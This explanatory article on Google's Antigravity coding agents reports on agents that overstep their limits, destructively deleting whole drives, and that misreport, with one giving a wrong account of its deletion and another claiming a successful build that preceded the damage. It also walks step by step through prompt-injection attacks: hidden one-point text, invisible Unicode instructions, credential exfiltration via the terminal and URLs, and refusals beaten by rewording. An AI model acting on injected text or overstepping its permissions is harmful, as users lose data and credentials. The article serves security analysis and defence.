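# Google Antigravity: agent features, deleted drives and prompt injection

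## What Google released in November 2025 and how its agents work

Google Antigravity is a software development tool in which AI agents write, run and test code. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and acting on the results. Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 model, as a free download for Windows, macOS and Linux. The first version was an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for editing, running and testing code. Google added the ability to hand a whole task to an agent and do something else while it works. A few settings determine how much an agent may do without a person's approval, and Google's default choices contributed a lot to the problems in the product's first weeks.

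### Origins in Windsurf and VS Code

Antigravity goes back to a deal Google made four months earlier. OpenAI had been about to buy Windsurf, a startup that made an AI code editor of the same name, for $3 billion. On 11 July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the exclusivity period on OpenAI's offer had expired and that Google had made its own deal. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff for its AI unit, DeepMind. Google paid about $2.4 billion for the people and licensing rights, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), and took no stake in the company. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* described the money as fees for a non-exclusive licence, which means Google did not get sole use of the technology. Both outlets got the figure from unnamed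 people familiar with the deal, and Google declined to discuss the terms.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the new staff would "advance our work in agentic coding". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, confirmed its purchase of what remained of Windsurf the following Monday, according to Bowden (2025) in *Windsurf Joins Cognition After Google Hires CEO in $2.4B Deal*. Cognition did not disclose the price, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

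Mohan's group built Antigravity next. On launch day, Mohan wrote that it came from his team, according to VentureBeat. A year later, *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), an article on Google's blog, introduced him as the Antigravity lead.

Google did not say in its announcement what the editor was built on. On launch day, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, called it "yet another VS Code fork" (Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*). VS Code is Microsoft's widely used code editor, and a fork is a separate program that starts from a copy of another program's code. A thread on the forum Hacker News drew more than 1,000 comments, many on this point, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Google's Antigravity IDE Sparks Forking Debate* (2025). The magazine also asked Antigravity's own assistant, which answered that it was a fork, but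 this is weak evidence because a model can easily be wrong about the software around it. Better evidence appeared later on Google's developer forum, in a user's bug report titled *"Always Proceed" Terminal Auto Execution does not auto-execute commands*. The report's version line lists an Antigravity release number next to one for the open-source edition of VS Code.

Windsurf is itself a VS Code fork, so Google could have started from either Microsoft's code or Windsurf's. Developers who searched Antigravity's code found leftover references to Cascade, Windsurf's proprietary agent. *Antigravity is the most expensive PORK to date* (short for "proprietary fork"), by Darko from Kilo, publicised the find along with screenshots of similar interfaces. Kilo sells a competing tool and had a strong incentive to promote the find, but there is also evidence that doesn't depend on Kilo. *Antigravity Grounded!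 Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that several flaws the blog had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025, before the Google deal, were also in Antigravity at launch. Two teams could make the same mistake independently, but Antigravity shared several flaws with Windsurf, was led by Windsurf's former chief executive, and was built under a licence to Windsurf's code, so it is much more likely that it inherited them.

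By 2026, industry reviewers treated Antigravity's origins as settled. Thoughtworks' *Google Antigravity* (2026) described it as a VS Code fork built on technology licensed from Windsurf, and Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, called the original release "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". The complaint was that Google had not disclosed this reuse. Nobody had shown that Google lacked the right to use either codebase. VS Code's licence allows this kind of reuse, and Google had paid to license Windsurf's technology.

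### The launch product and the case for it

Antigravity's Editor looked much like other AI code editors, with code completion as the user typed and an agent in a side panel. The Agent Manager was newer, a separate view where the user could start several agents on different projects and check on each one when convenient. Agents could also work in a browser. Willison describes a new Chrome extension that let an agent open and test the web application it was building.

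While they worked, agents produced what Google calls Artifacts: task lists, implementation plans, screenshots, browser recordings, and a final "walkthrough" of what the agent had done. Users could comment on an Artifact much as they would on a shared document, and the agent would incorporate the comment without stopping, according to Google's developer-blog post on the launch (Google, 2025). Agents also saved useful context and pieces of code to a knowledge base for later tasks. Users could choose between Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The preview was free for individuals.

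Google called this approach "agent-first" and justified it by what the models could now do. In the launch announcement, partly reproduced in TechSpot's *Google Antigravity*, Google wrote that models such as Gemini 3 could run for longer without intervention while moving between editor, terminal and browser. They could not yet do so for days at a time, but Google thought that was getting closer. A user who no longer follows each step has little use for a chat panel inside an editor and instead needs a place to start agents and check their progress. The announcement compared the Agent Manager to mission control.

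VentureBeat lists trust as one of four principles Google set out for Antigravity, along with autonomy, feedback and self-improvement. Some coding tools show the user every action, and others show only the finished code. Google thought neither approach earned users' trust, so it designed Artifacts to show enough for users to judge the work without reading the raw log.

A screen recording of a new page loading properly is decent evidence that the page works, but it shows very little about which commands the agent ran or which files it read. The agent also produces this evidence itself.

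Early users ran into errors and usage limits. Willison found the product more interesting than it first looked and used it on one of his own projects, until an error about an overloaded model provider ended the session. VentureBeat reported errors and slow generation. Two days after launch, *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that some users had used up their free quota in about twenty minutes. In *AntiGravity Review*, a thread on Google's forum, one user described several days of errors and quota messages, followed by an evening, on 21 November, when everything ran smoothly. Many of these problems look like the result of a capacity shortage in launch week. In early December Google raised the limits for paying subscribers and moved free users to a weekly quota.

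### Permission settings and their launch defaults

A developer can usually undo an agent's edit to the wrong file, but a terminal command can do more harm. A terminal command is a typed instruction to the operating system. It runs with the permissions of the user who started the program, so an agent with terminal access can in principle delete or send anything that user could.

On first start, Antigravity offered four levels of autonomy and recommended "agent-assisted development", which lets the agent decide when to consult the user. The security firm PromptArmor accepted the recommended settings by clicking "next" and listed them in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. The table combines that list with the options in two of Google's documentation pages, *Agent Modes / Settings* and *Allowlist / Denylist*. The workspace is the project folder that the user has opened. The .gitignore file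 lists what the version-control program Git should leave out of the project's shared history, and developers commonly include files with passwords in that list.

| Setting | What it controls | Launch default |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding choice | Agent-driven (rarely asks), agent-assisted, review-driven (the user approves each step) or custom | Agent-assisted, marked as recommended |
| Terminal execution | Off: asks before every command except those on an allow list. Auto: the agent decides whether to ask. Turbo: runs everything except commands on a deny list | Auto |
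| Artifact review | Always Proceed, Agent Decides or Request Review | Agent Decides |
| Access to files listed in .gitignore | Whether the agent's file reader may open them | Off |
| Access outside the workspace | Whether the agent may view and edit files elsewhere on the computer | Off, except for Antigravity's own data folder |
| Browser allowlist | Sites the agent's browser may open without asking | A list pre-filled by Google, which the user can edit |
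| Workspace trust prompt | Whether the user trusts the origin of a folder's contents | Asks when the user opens a new folder, as VS Code does |

On macOS and Linux, an entry on the terminal's allowlist or denylist matches a command only if the command begins with the same words. A denylist therefore stops only the forms of a command that its author thought of, and under Turbo there is no other check. For the browser, Google keeps a denylist of dangerous sites on its own servers. This list overrides the user's allowlist, and if the server does not respond, the browser refuses to open the page. A change to the terminal setting applies only from the next message, so switching from Turbo to Off does not affect a response already under way.

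Antigravity had no setting to require approval for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data, such as a company's database or its list of open bugs. Embrace The Red found that once the user had added an MCP connection, the agent could call any of its tools without asking, unless the user had switched that tool off.

When users first started Antigravity, Google showed a notice warning them about the risk of data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outsider without permission. But the settings it recommended on the following screens left most decisions to the agent. Google later added a stricter mode. In its tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, written after the editor became a separate product in 2026, Google tells newcomers to choose review-driven development.

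### One request, step by step

The first use Google described in its launch post was having an agent write a feature, start the application from the terminal and check the result in the browser. For example, a developer with a small web application that sorts photos might ask an agent to add a page that shows likely duplicates.

When the developer opens the project folder, the trust prompt appears, and the developer accepts it because the code is their own. The developer then chooses between two modes for the conversation. In Fast mode, the agent starts work directly, which suits small jobs such as renaming a variable. In Planning mode, it researches the task first and produces Artifacts. The developer picks Planning and types the request.

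The agent reads the code to see how the existing pages work. It needs no approval for this because the files are inside the workspace. If the photos are in a folder elsewhere on the disk, the agent's file tools can't access them unless the developer changes the default setting. The file reader also can't open the file containing the password for the application's online storage, because .gitignore lists that file. If the description of the new page is in the team's bug tracker, the agent can fetch it through MCP, again without approval.

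The agent next writes an implementation plan. Under Request Review, it would then stop and wait for comments, while under Always Proceed it would continue without waiting. Under the default, Agent Decides, the agent judges whether a person needs to review the plan, and it may well decide that a duplicates page is too routine for that.

The agent then edits the code. By default, it doesn't ask before each edit inside the workspace, but the developer can review the changes afterwards.

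The new page needs an extra software library to compare images. The agent has to run terminal commands to install the library and start the application. With the setting on Off, the developer would have to approve each command unless it was on the allow list. On Turbo, both commands would run immediately without approval. One developer who later reported a wiped drive was using Turbo. On Auto, the agent would decide whether to ask for approval before running these commands.

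The file restrictions from the earlier step apply to the agent's file tools but not to terminal commands, which run with all the developer's permissions. In PromptArmor's test, an agent that could not open a password file with its file reader printed the contents from the terminal.

Finally, if the developer has set up the browser feature, the main agent starts a subagent that operates the web browser. The subagent opens the new page, clicks through some duplicates and takes a screenshot. It does this without asking if the address is on the allowlist; otherwise, the developer sees a prompt with an "always allow" button, and one click adds the site to the list for future visits. The main agent then writes its walkthrough and reports that it has finished.

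With the recommended settings, the developer might answer only the trust prompt at the start and perhaps a browser prompt near the end. The agent decides whether to ask anything else.

### Indirect prompt injection

That judgement is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a source file, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them.

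The weakness comes from how language models take in text. Google's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the results of tool calls all reach the model as one sequence. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight. But the same network processes all of it, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference. A conventional program can pass a customer's name to a database in a slot that the database will never treat as a command. A language model has no such slot, so it may follow a sentence in a web page that reads like an instruction.

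Models often refuse requests that look malicious, but Embrace The Red got past those refusals with both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Antigravity. It argues that a model's refusal should not count as a security boundary. On the Auto setting, there was often little other protection, because the model that had just read the planted text also decided whether a command was safe to run without asking the user.

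## The first security reports and Google's response

Google received the first report of a way to attack Antigravity within a day of the launch. By 25 November 2025, two security companies and two independent researchers had published demonstrations in which the agents leaked data or ran an attacker's code. Google had already listed some of the risks publicly and said it was working on fixes, so the argument was largely about whether a warning was enough.

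### A poisoned integration guide

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer wants to connect an application to a payments feature from the software company Oracle and gives the agent the address of an integration guide found online. Halfway down, the guide contains a paragraph in one-point type that a person would almost certainly miss but the agent reads like any other text.

The hidden paragraph advertised a made-up tool for visualising code. To use it, the agent supposedly had to collect a few pieces of the developer's code and the credentials for the application's cloud storage. The agent accepted this as part of its task, read the project and tried to open the credentials file. When its file reader blocked the attempt, the agent printed the file from the terminal instead. It then built a web address containing the credentials and code, and told the browser subagent to open it. A browser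 sends the full address to the server when it loads a page, so the attacker could read the credentials and code in the server's log.

Antigravity had three guards that might have prevented this. The file restriction failed because it didn't cover terminal commands, and according to PromptArmor, Gemini used them to get around the restriction without being told to.

The browser allowlist failed because Google's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Developers use such services for testing, but attackers can use them just as easily to collect stolen data. Google could easily remove that entry, but PromptArmor had also found three other ways to leak data without the browser.

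Allowlists at other companies have failed in similar ways. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes two cases from January 2026. The email assistant Superhuman allowed requests to a Google Docs domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could make it submit stolen emails to a form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed requests to Anthropic's own servers, and PromptArmor got it to upload files there using the attacker's account. An allowlist is only safe if attackers can't receive data through any site on it, which is hard to guarantee.

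Human review failed because the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for it, and by then the agent was following the attacker's instructions. A developer watching the chat could have noticed something odd and stopped the agent, but in the Agent Manager the agent could well have been running unwatched.

The attack needed both the recommended settings and the browser tools, which the user has to set up separately, though they were one of the product's main attractions. PromptArmor gives no success rate, and models don't respond the same way every time, so it is unclear how often the attack would work. Requiring approval for every terminal command would probably have protected the credentials, since the developer would have seen a request to print the file. It would have done less to protect the source code, which the agent could read without the terminal.

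### Rehberger's five issues and the image leak

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, published five issues in Antigravity on 25 November:

- **Remote commands.** Text planted in a source file could lead the agent to download a program and run it, under the default terminal setting.
- **Invisible instructions.** Gemini follows text written in special Unicode characters that don't appear on screen.
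- **Unapproved MCP calls.** The agent could use any connected tool without asking.
- **Leaks through the page reader.** The agent's tool for fetching web pages also worked without approval, and could carry the contents of a password file to an attacker's server.
- **Leaks through images.** The agent could put private data into the address of an image, and Antigravity would send the data out when it loaded the image.

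Rehberger identifies the last two as flaws inherited from Windsurf and known since at least May 2025. He had first reported the invisible characters to Google when its chatbot was called Bard, and Google had not addressed them in the model or its API. They make the other attacks harder to catch because even a careful reviewer can't see the planted text. In one demonstration, he hid instructions in a bug tracker ticket. When the developer asked the agent to fetch the ticket through MCP, the attacker gained control of the developer's computer.

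The remote-command attack took some work because Rehberger had to get past the models' refusals. He doesn't consider refusals a security boundary, meaning a limit the software enforces whatever the model outputs. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model stops refusing it. He found that planning mode and longer reasoning made the agent harder to fool, but not reliably. He advised developers to approve terminal commands by hand or use another editor until Google fixed the problems.

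A researcher known as p1njc70r had described the image leak on Twitter the week before. According to the post, which Willison quotes, an attacker could plant the instructions in code comments, documentation or an MCP server. Google classed the report as "intended behavior". Google is unlikely to have intended the editor to send passwords to strangers, and the label makes more sense given how its bug-bounty programme works.

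### Mindgard's report and the known-issues page

Google pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws, but only for the first report of each flaw. It lists known issues in Antigravity on a public page and doesn't pay for reports of them. In November, the page had two entries, one on using prompt injection to steal data and one on using it to run commands. Google wrote of the data theft issue that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", as Willison quoted it on Hacker News.

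A report by Aaron Portnoy, head researcher at the security startup Mindgard, tested where this list ended. He found that a malicious project, once the user had marked its folder as trusted, could make the agent plant code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after a reinstall. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) gives the dates:

- **19 November:** Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it.
- **20 November:** Google says it is investigating.
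- **21 November:** Google closes the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and says it already knows about the issue. Mindgard objects, and Google reopens the report.
- **25 November:** Mindgard publishes. Later that day, Google passes the report to the product team to decide whether a fix is needed. Its initial view is that the flaw isn't severe enough for a reward, but a panel will look again.

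Mindgard had a good case for objecting. Google's entry on running commands covered only users who had the terminal setting on Auto or Turbo, and asked researchers to file a report if an attack worked with the setting on Off. Portnoy's attack worked with it on Off and every other setting at its strictest. The trust prompt was little help because the agent never finished loading in a folder the user declined to trust.

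Mindgard also noticed that Google had changed the page by 25 November without telling the company. The entry on data theft had mentioned only leaks through formatted text, and Google widened it to cover tool calls and "other means", though neither version describes Portnoy's flaw. Mindgard calls this a stealth edit, but Google may have been updating the list as reports came in, since the new wording fits Rehberger's page-reader leak well.

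It is unclear whether Google fixed the flaw. Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives dates for discovery, report and publication but none for a fix. *Vibe Check* (2026), which Mindgard published in April, covers flaws in Antigravity and three other tools. Mindgard writes that some have been fixed and others are being addressed, but does not specify which.

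| Researcher | Date | Possible harm | Settings required | Google's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1njc70r | Public the week before 25 November | Theft of private data through an image address | None specified | Intended behaviour |
| Portnoy, Mindgard | Reported 19 November, public 25 November | Attacker's code runs at every start | Any, once the user trusts the folder | Intended behaviour, already known |
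| Rehberger, Embrace The Red | Public 25 November | Attacker's code runs; theft of private data; misuse of connected tools | Auto for terminal commands; an MCP connection for the tool flaw | Known issues, with fixes under way |
| PromptArmor | Public by 25 November | Theft of credentials and source code | Recommended settings, with browser tools set up | None, as PromptArmor did not report it first |

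### Was a warning enough?

Google had been fairly open about the risk. Besides the notice at first start, it warned in the trust prompt that a folder's contents could lead an agent to leak or lose data, and it published the known issues while it worked on fixes. The Mainstream's *Google’s Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company said the Antigravity team "takes all security issues seriously" and encouraged researchers to report more issues.

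Other coding tools shared the underlying problem. Cursor, a competing editor, had also answered a report of stolen credentials in August 2025 by calling it a known issue. One commenter on Hacker News argued that every coding agent with command-line access has the same weakness. Another asked why Google had given the agent a terminal when a few restricted file tools would do. Willison replied that agents are far more useful when they can run the code they write, and that this code can read any file the user can.

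PromptArmor replied that the warning relied on users behaving in a way the product discouraged. The company found it "extremely implausible" that people with several agents running in the background would check every action and keep sensitive data away from them. It decided not to report the attack privately before publishing because Google had indicated that it already knew about such risks.

That last decision is open to question. Willison said the known-issues page covers attacks through the browser agent, but the page text that Mindgard reproduces excludes the browser agent. PromptArmor's attack used the browser subagent to send the data out, so Google might have accepted it as a new report.

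PromptArmor still has the stronger argument on the main point. Google cannot fairly be blamed for prompt injection itself, because nobody knows how to make a language model immune to it. But Google could have asked for approval before an MCP call, or left a data-collecting service off its list of trusted sites. Rehberger called the changes needed for safer defaults "relatively simple bug fixes". Google had not shipped a comprehensive patch by late November, according to CybersecAsia's *Another wakeup call about the risks of AI-driven development tools* (2025), and it did not release its stricter Secure Mode until December.

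Google later told Fortune that its general approach is to train Gemini to resist injected instructions and to enforce policies that can block an agent's planned action or ask the user about it (Lazzaro, 2025, *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*). Google had said in November that this enforcement was missing for Antigravity's access to sensitive files.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described this combination of permissions in June 2025, before Antigravity existed. It lists three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker might control, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into stealing data. Willison doesn't trust filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.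 He advises removing one of the three capabilities and thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

The agent in PromptArmor's report read a web page written by a stranger. It also had access to the developer's code and credentials, and it could open an outside web address through the browser subagent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

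- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or there has to be another reliable check. "Change state" covers actions like deleting files or installing a program, so the rule also applies to attacks that steal nothing, such as Rehberger's remote commands.

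One reader on Hacker News thought PromptArmor's attack used only two of the properties in Meta's rule, because opening a web page changes nothing that the agent controls. Others pointed out that the third property includes external communication, and the reader conceded. Antigravity therefore needed a reliable check under Meta's rule, and the recommended settings didn't provide one because they let the agent decide whether to ask the user.

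To restrict the third property, Meta also gives the example of a travel assistant that could open only addresses from trusted sources, never one it has put together itself. This would have stopped PromptArmor's attack, in which the agent had to write the stolen data into an address. Anthropic used a similar restriction for Claude's web-fetching tool, but it had a gap. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Claude to spell out a user's name by following a series of links, one letter at a time. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links found on pages it had fetched.

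Developers can also limit what an attacker gains. In his post on PromptArmor's attack, Willison advised them to give coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker who steals these credentials can't reach the live application or run up a huge bill. The source code is still exposed, but for many companies that would be less urgent.

Meta admits that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that its rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also names background work as a hard case, because stopping to ask a person can be "disruptive or ineffective". The Agent Manager was meant for this kind of work. Google could follow the rule by cutting permissions, but relying on frequent approvals would mean giving up much of what it was selling.

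### Demonstrations and real victims

None of the four reports describes a real victim. In mid-December 2025, Lazzaro wrote that no breach of AI coding tools had yet caused a wide-scale attack, though there had been some exploits and near-misses. In the closest call, a hacker added instructions to wipe users' files to the official extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q, and the compromised version was available for two days. Amazon said the incident affected no customer resources.

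In *COMPROMISED MCP KEY*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user reported that the agent's browser had visited an advertising site and downloaded an unknown file. The user blamed a hidden instruction, perhaps from Stitch, a design tool connected through MCP. The log in the post shows that the agent was trying to fetch two page designs from two addresses, the first of which was missing the "google" part of its domain name. That address led to the advertising site, and the complete one triggered the download. The agent probably just copied the first address wrongly, and the file may well have been one of the designs.

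SecurityWeek's *Google Antigravity in Crosshairs of Security Researchers, Cybercriminals* reports that criminals have used Antigravity's reputation to deliver malware. That doesn't require any flaw in its agents, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used prompt injection against real users. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because someone whose password leaked through a web address might never find out how the thief got it.

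## Reports of deleted drives and files

Users who reported losing data to Antigravity's agents describe ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. Several had asked for something routine, such as clearing temporary files, and the agent deleted far more than they wanted. The best-known case happened nine days after launch.

### The D drive case

The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the case to 27 November 2025. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. He knows a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript and doesn't consider himself a developer. He wanted an app that would let him rate his photos and sort them into folders by rating.

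While he was troubleshooting the app, he needed to restart its server, which required clearing its cache, a store of temporary files that the software can rebuild. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he asked the agent to clear it. Because he was using Turbo mode, the agent ran the deletion without asking him. The command should have emptied one folder in the project, but it targeted the root of drive D, the top folder that contains everything else on the drive.

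Tassos asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete the whole drive. It answered that he "absolutely did not", called the deletion "a critical failure on my part" and wrote that it was "deeply, deeply sorry". It also suggested recovery software or a professional, as TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* recounts. Tassos had already tried the recovery program Recuva, which couldn't restore any of his images or videos, according to Fudzilla (2025). But he had copies of most of the files on another drive, so he lost much less than the headlines suggested.

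He backed up his account with an 11-minute video of the damage and the agent's replies. He had little to gain from making the story up, since he asked for anonymity, admitted his own part in the deletion and said he still loved Google's products. Google didn't dispute the story either. The agent very probably did wipe the drive. The cause is much less certain, because the public explanation comes mostly from the agent's answers to pointed questions afterward, and a language model can write a convincing account of an error even when the account is wrong.

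A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company was "actively investigating what this developer encountered". Google does not appear to have published a finding. The AI Incident Database lists none, but its entry is based on two news reports from 2025 and might not include a later statement.

### The C drive case

*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss on 21 July 2026. The user had been running automated jobs for months to download scientific journals and process maps. When a download failed, the user told the agent to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent instead targeted the root of drive C, which held Windows and the user's personal files. The computer froze, and the user had to reinstall the operating system.

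The user's messages conflict on two important points. The user first wrote that decades of files were unrecoverable, but later reported getting most of them back from cloud copies. The user also first wrote that the agent ran the command automatically under the default configuration, but in the later message described granting one permission request after another, so it is unclear whether the user approved this command. The user also blames the deletion for having to reinstall the motherboard's firmware, which is doubtful because the firmware isn't on the hard drive.

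Others on the forum had little sympathy. One wrote that "a program is a program, it does what you tell it to do". Another argued that anyone who gives an agent unrestricted access is fully responsible for the damage. The first reply does not address the user's complaint, which was that the agent had been asked to delete that session's folders and deleted something else.

The user answered that approval requests lose their value when they come too often. After an agent has worked properly for hours, the user said, people trust it and keep clicking "approve" so the job can continue. They also argued that an agent isn't much use as an automated assistant if someone has to check every line it writes for a command that could erase the disk. This is a good argument against relying on approvals, but it also suggests that the user may have approved the deletion.

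In one reply, a developer who used Antigravity on Linux and Windows said its models handled PowerShell, a Windows command shell, very badly. The developer preferred to have the agent write Python scripts instead.

### Emptied files and a destructive Undo

Python scripts can destroy files too. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, by _Z11, describes an agent that used a short Python command to edit many files at once while restructuring firmware code. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which immediately emptied the file and left nothing to read. This affected about 54 files, many of which shrank to a single blank line.

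The agent had reported a successful build, but the build had run before the damage. The user then tried Antigravity's Undo function, which did nothing and showed no error. The user restored the project from Git and lost any work not yet saved there. Support replied on the forum that they couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version number and any logs. The user's explanation is still convincing, because a command of that form empties a file every time.

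In another report, Undo removed files. *Bug Report* describes a user who clicked the restore icon on an earlier message, expecting the files to return to their state at that point. Antigravity instead offered to delete files that the agent had changed later, and if the user confirmed, it removed them completely. This happened to a second user twice in one day, and they recovered the files from Git. Google's support first said it had escalated the issue, and later said the issue "should now be resolved". This looks like a bug in Antigravity's code, so a better model wouldn't have prevented it.

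In April 2026, Tolochko wrote in *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* that the agent had removed a core file from a messaging app when asked to make a limited change. Tolochko later called it the fourth such incident and asked for a refund. Google support replied that it had passed the report to an internal team. Another user insisted that Tolochko must have approved the deletion, because Antigravity asks by default. Tolochko said the settings had not changed since installation. If those settings matched the launch defaults, the agent could have decided that the command didn't need approval.

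*Antigravity Delete My C* reports two deletions, the first of which erased the recovery phrases for a cryptocurrency wallet. A recovery program restored about 500,000 files without their names, and the user gave up. In *The Day I Asked AI to Clean Up My Project*, a developer describes asking the agent to remove unnecessary files from a nearly finished application. The agent deleted the whole project folder and much else on the drive.

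These posts show that the D drive case wasn't a one-off, but not how common such losses are. Calculating a rate would require the number of users or, better, the number of deletions the agents ran. The number of losses is also unknown, because some people never post about theirs and some posts may be wrong about the cause.

### How one folder can become a whole drive

In both drive cases, the agent deleted files with rmdir, a Windows command that removes folders. By default, rmdir deletes only empty folders. According to Microsoft's documentation, the /s option deletes a folder with everything inside it, and /q skips the request for confirmation. The agent used both options. In Tassos's case, Turbo mode had already removed Antigravity's approval step, so /q removed his last chance to stop the deletion.

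The Recycle Bin is part of Windows' graphical interface, and rmdir doesn't use it. The agent wrongly told Tassos that the files had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of /q. This error is another reason not to rely on the rest of its account.

Deleted data can stay on a disk until something overwrites it, so recovery programs can sometimes restore it. But solid-state drives usually clear the freed space after a deletion, and these programs often find only empty files. If Tassos had such a drive, that would explain why Recuva failed.

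The best evidence on how rmdir can end up with the wrong target comes from Cursor, the competing editor, whose users have reported several wiped drives. Its staff trace them to a known problem with quotation marks, which arises when one Windows command shell passes a command to another:

1. The agent works in PowerShell, but the /s and /q options belong to the older shell, cmd.exe. It therefore starts cmd.exe from PowerShell and passes it the whole deletion command inside quotation marks.
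2. The folder's path has its own quotation marks, in case it contains spaces. The agent puts a backslash before each of these inner marks to show that they are part of the text, as many programming languages require.
3. PowerShell uses a backtick for this, as the technology site Notebookcheck points out. It treats the backslash as an ordinary character and the first inner quotation mark as the end of the text.
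4. Cmd.exe then receives a deletion command with a lone backslash as its target. On Windows, a path that starts with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive, so rmdir begins deleting there.

A user's log from 28 July 2026 shows a case like this. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, reports that a Cursor agent tried to remove one temporary folder after converting a spreadsheet:

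| | Path |
|---|---|
| As the agent intended | `d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect` |
| As misread | `\` (the root of drive D) |

Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The command ended with an error, which the agent took to mean that it had failed to remove the temporary folder, although the error messages listed folders from all over the drive. Cursor's staff agreed with the user about the quoting problem and said they were tracking it.

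*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a report from June, has similar evidence. The agent had moved a project to another drive and then tried to remove the empty folder it had left behind. Cursor's log lists many files that Windows blocked from deletion. Their paths start with a backslash and no drive letter, as would be expected if the command's target had been cut to a single backslash.

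Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove temporary Python folders. The script wiped drive F because, as with Cursor, the path had become just a backslash.

For Antigravity, this explanation is only a hypothesis. It fits the C drive case well, because the agent quoted its own command with a lone backslash as the target. That quote is better evidence than the rest of the agent's account, because a model can copy a command from earlier in the conversation more reliably than it can explain what went wrong. The explanation fits Tassos's case less well. The AI Incident Database gives the target there as D:\, but the quoting failure would have left out the drive letter. The agent may have added the letter when it described the command afterwards. The user who wrote the June report on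 Cursor also added a letter, giving the target as C:\ although the log shows paths without one.

Another proposed explanation is a space in the folder's name. *Google Antigravity Data Loss Alert*, a blog post by remio, a company that sells an AI assistant, gives the example of a project in a folder called "AI Projects" on drive D. If the path isn't in quotation marks, the command shell splits it at the space and treats D:\AI as the full path. That could delete the wrong folder, but not the whole drive. The post says the command might end up at D:\ if the logic is "particularly unfortunate", but doesn't explain how. An unquoted space would reach the root only if it came straight after D:\, and very few folder names start with a space.

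The quoting failure is therefore the better of the two explanations. In Tassos's case, the agent may instead have just written the wrong path, without any confusion between shells.

### Who was responsible?

Tassos accepted part of the blame. Many people on Reddit pointed out that he had chosen Turbo mode, which wasn't the default. Users are also responsible for their backups, and his backups saved most of his files.

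A May 2026 copy of Google's terms for Antigravity makes the user "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and for deciding what it can access. Google revised the terms around 1 December, but the changes Sharma (2026) describes in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* concern account suspensions and third-party tools. The responsibility clause may protect Google in a dispute, but it doesn't settle whether Google designed the product with enough care.

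Tassos argued that Google shared responsibility because it had built a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". That overstates it a little, since Turbo mode had a deny list to which he could have added rmdir. But a hobbyist who has never heard of rmdir won't think to do that. Google had advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals, and Tassos said that nothing during setup had suggested backups or an isolated environment.

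Switching Turbo mode off might not have prevented the deletion. If the quoting failure was the cause, he would have seen a command that named the correct folder. To spot the danger, he would have needed to know how two command shells treat a backslash. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* (Cuckoo_guo, 2026), Cursor's staff accept that reviewing commands doesn't catch this problem well, though they still recommend it. In the June thread, they also agree that constant approval requests lead people to click "OK" on reflex.

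A user in that thread suggested asking for approval only for commands that delete whole folders, so that requests would be rare enough for people to read. Cursor's staff called this the right direction, especially when the real target is a drive's root, the user's home folder or anything above the workspace. The check has to use the path the shell will act on, because the text of the command can look harmless. The agent could also delete folders through a file tool that takes the path directly, which would avoid the quoting problem. A sandbox, which Google later added to Antigravity, can limit the damage even when the path is wrong.

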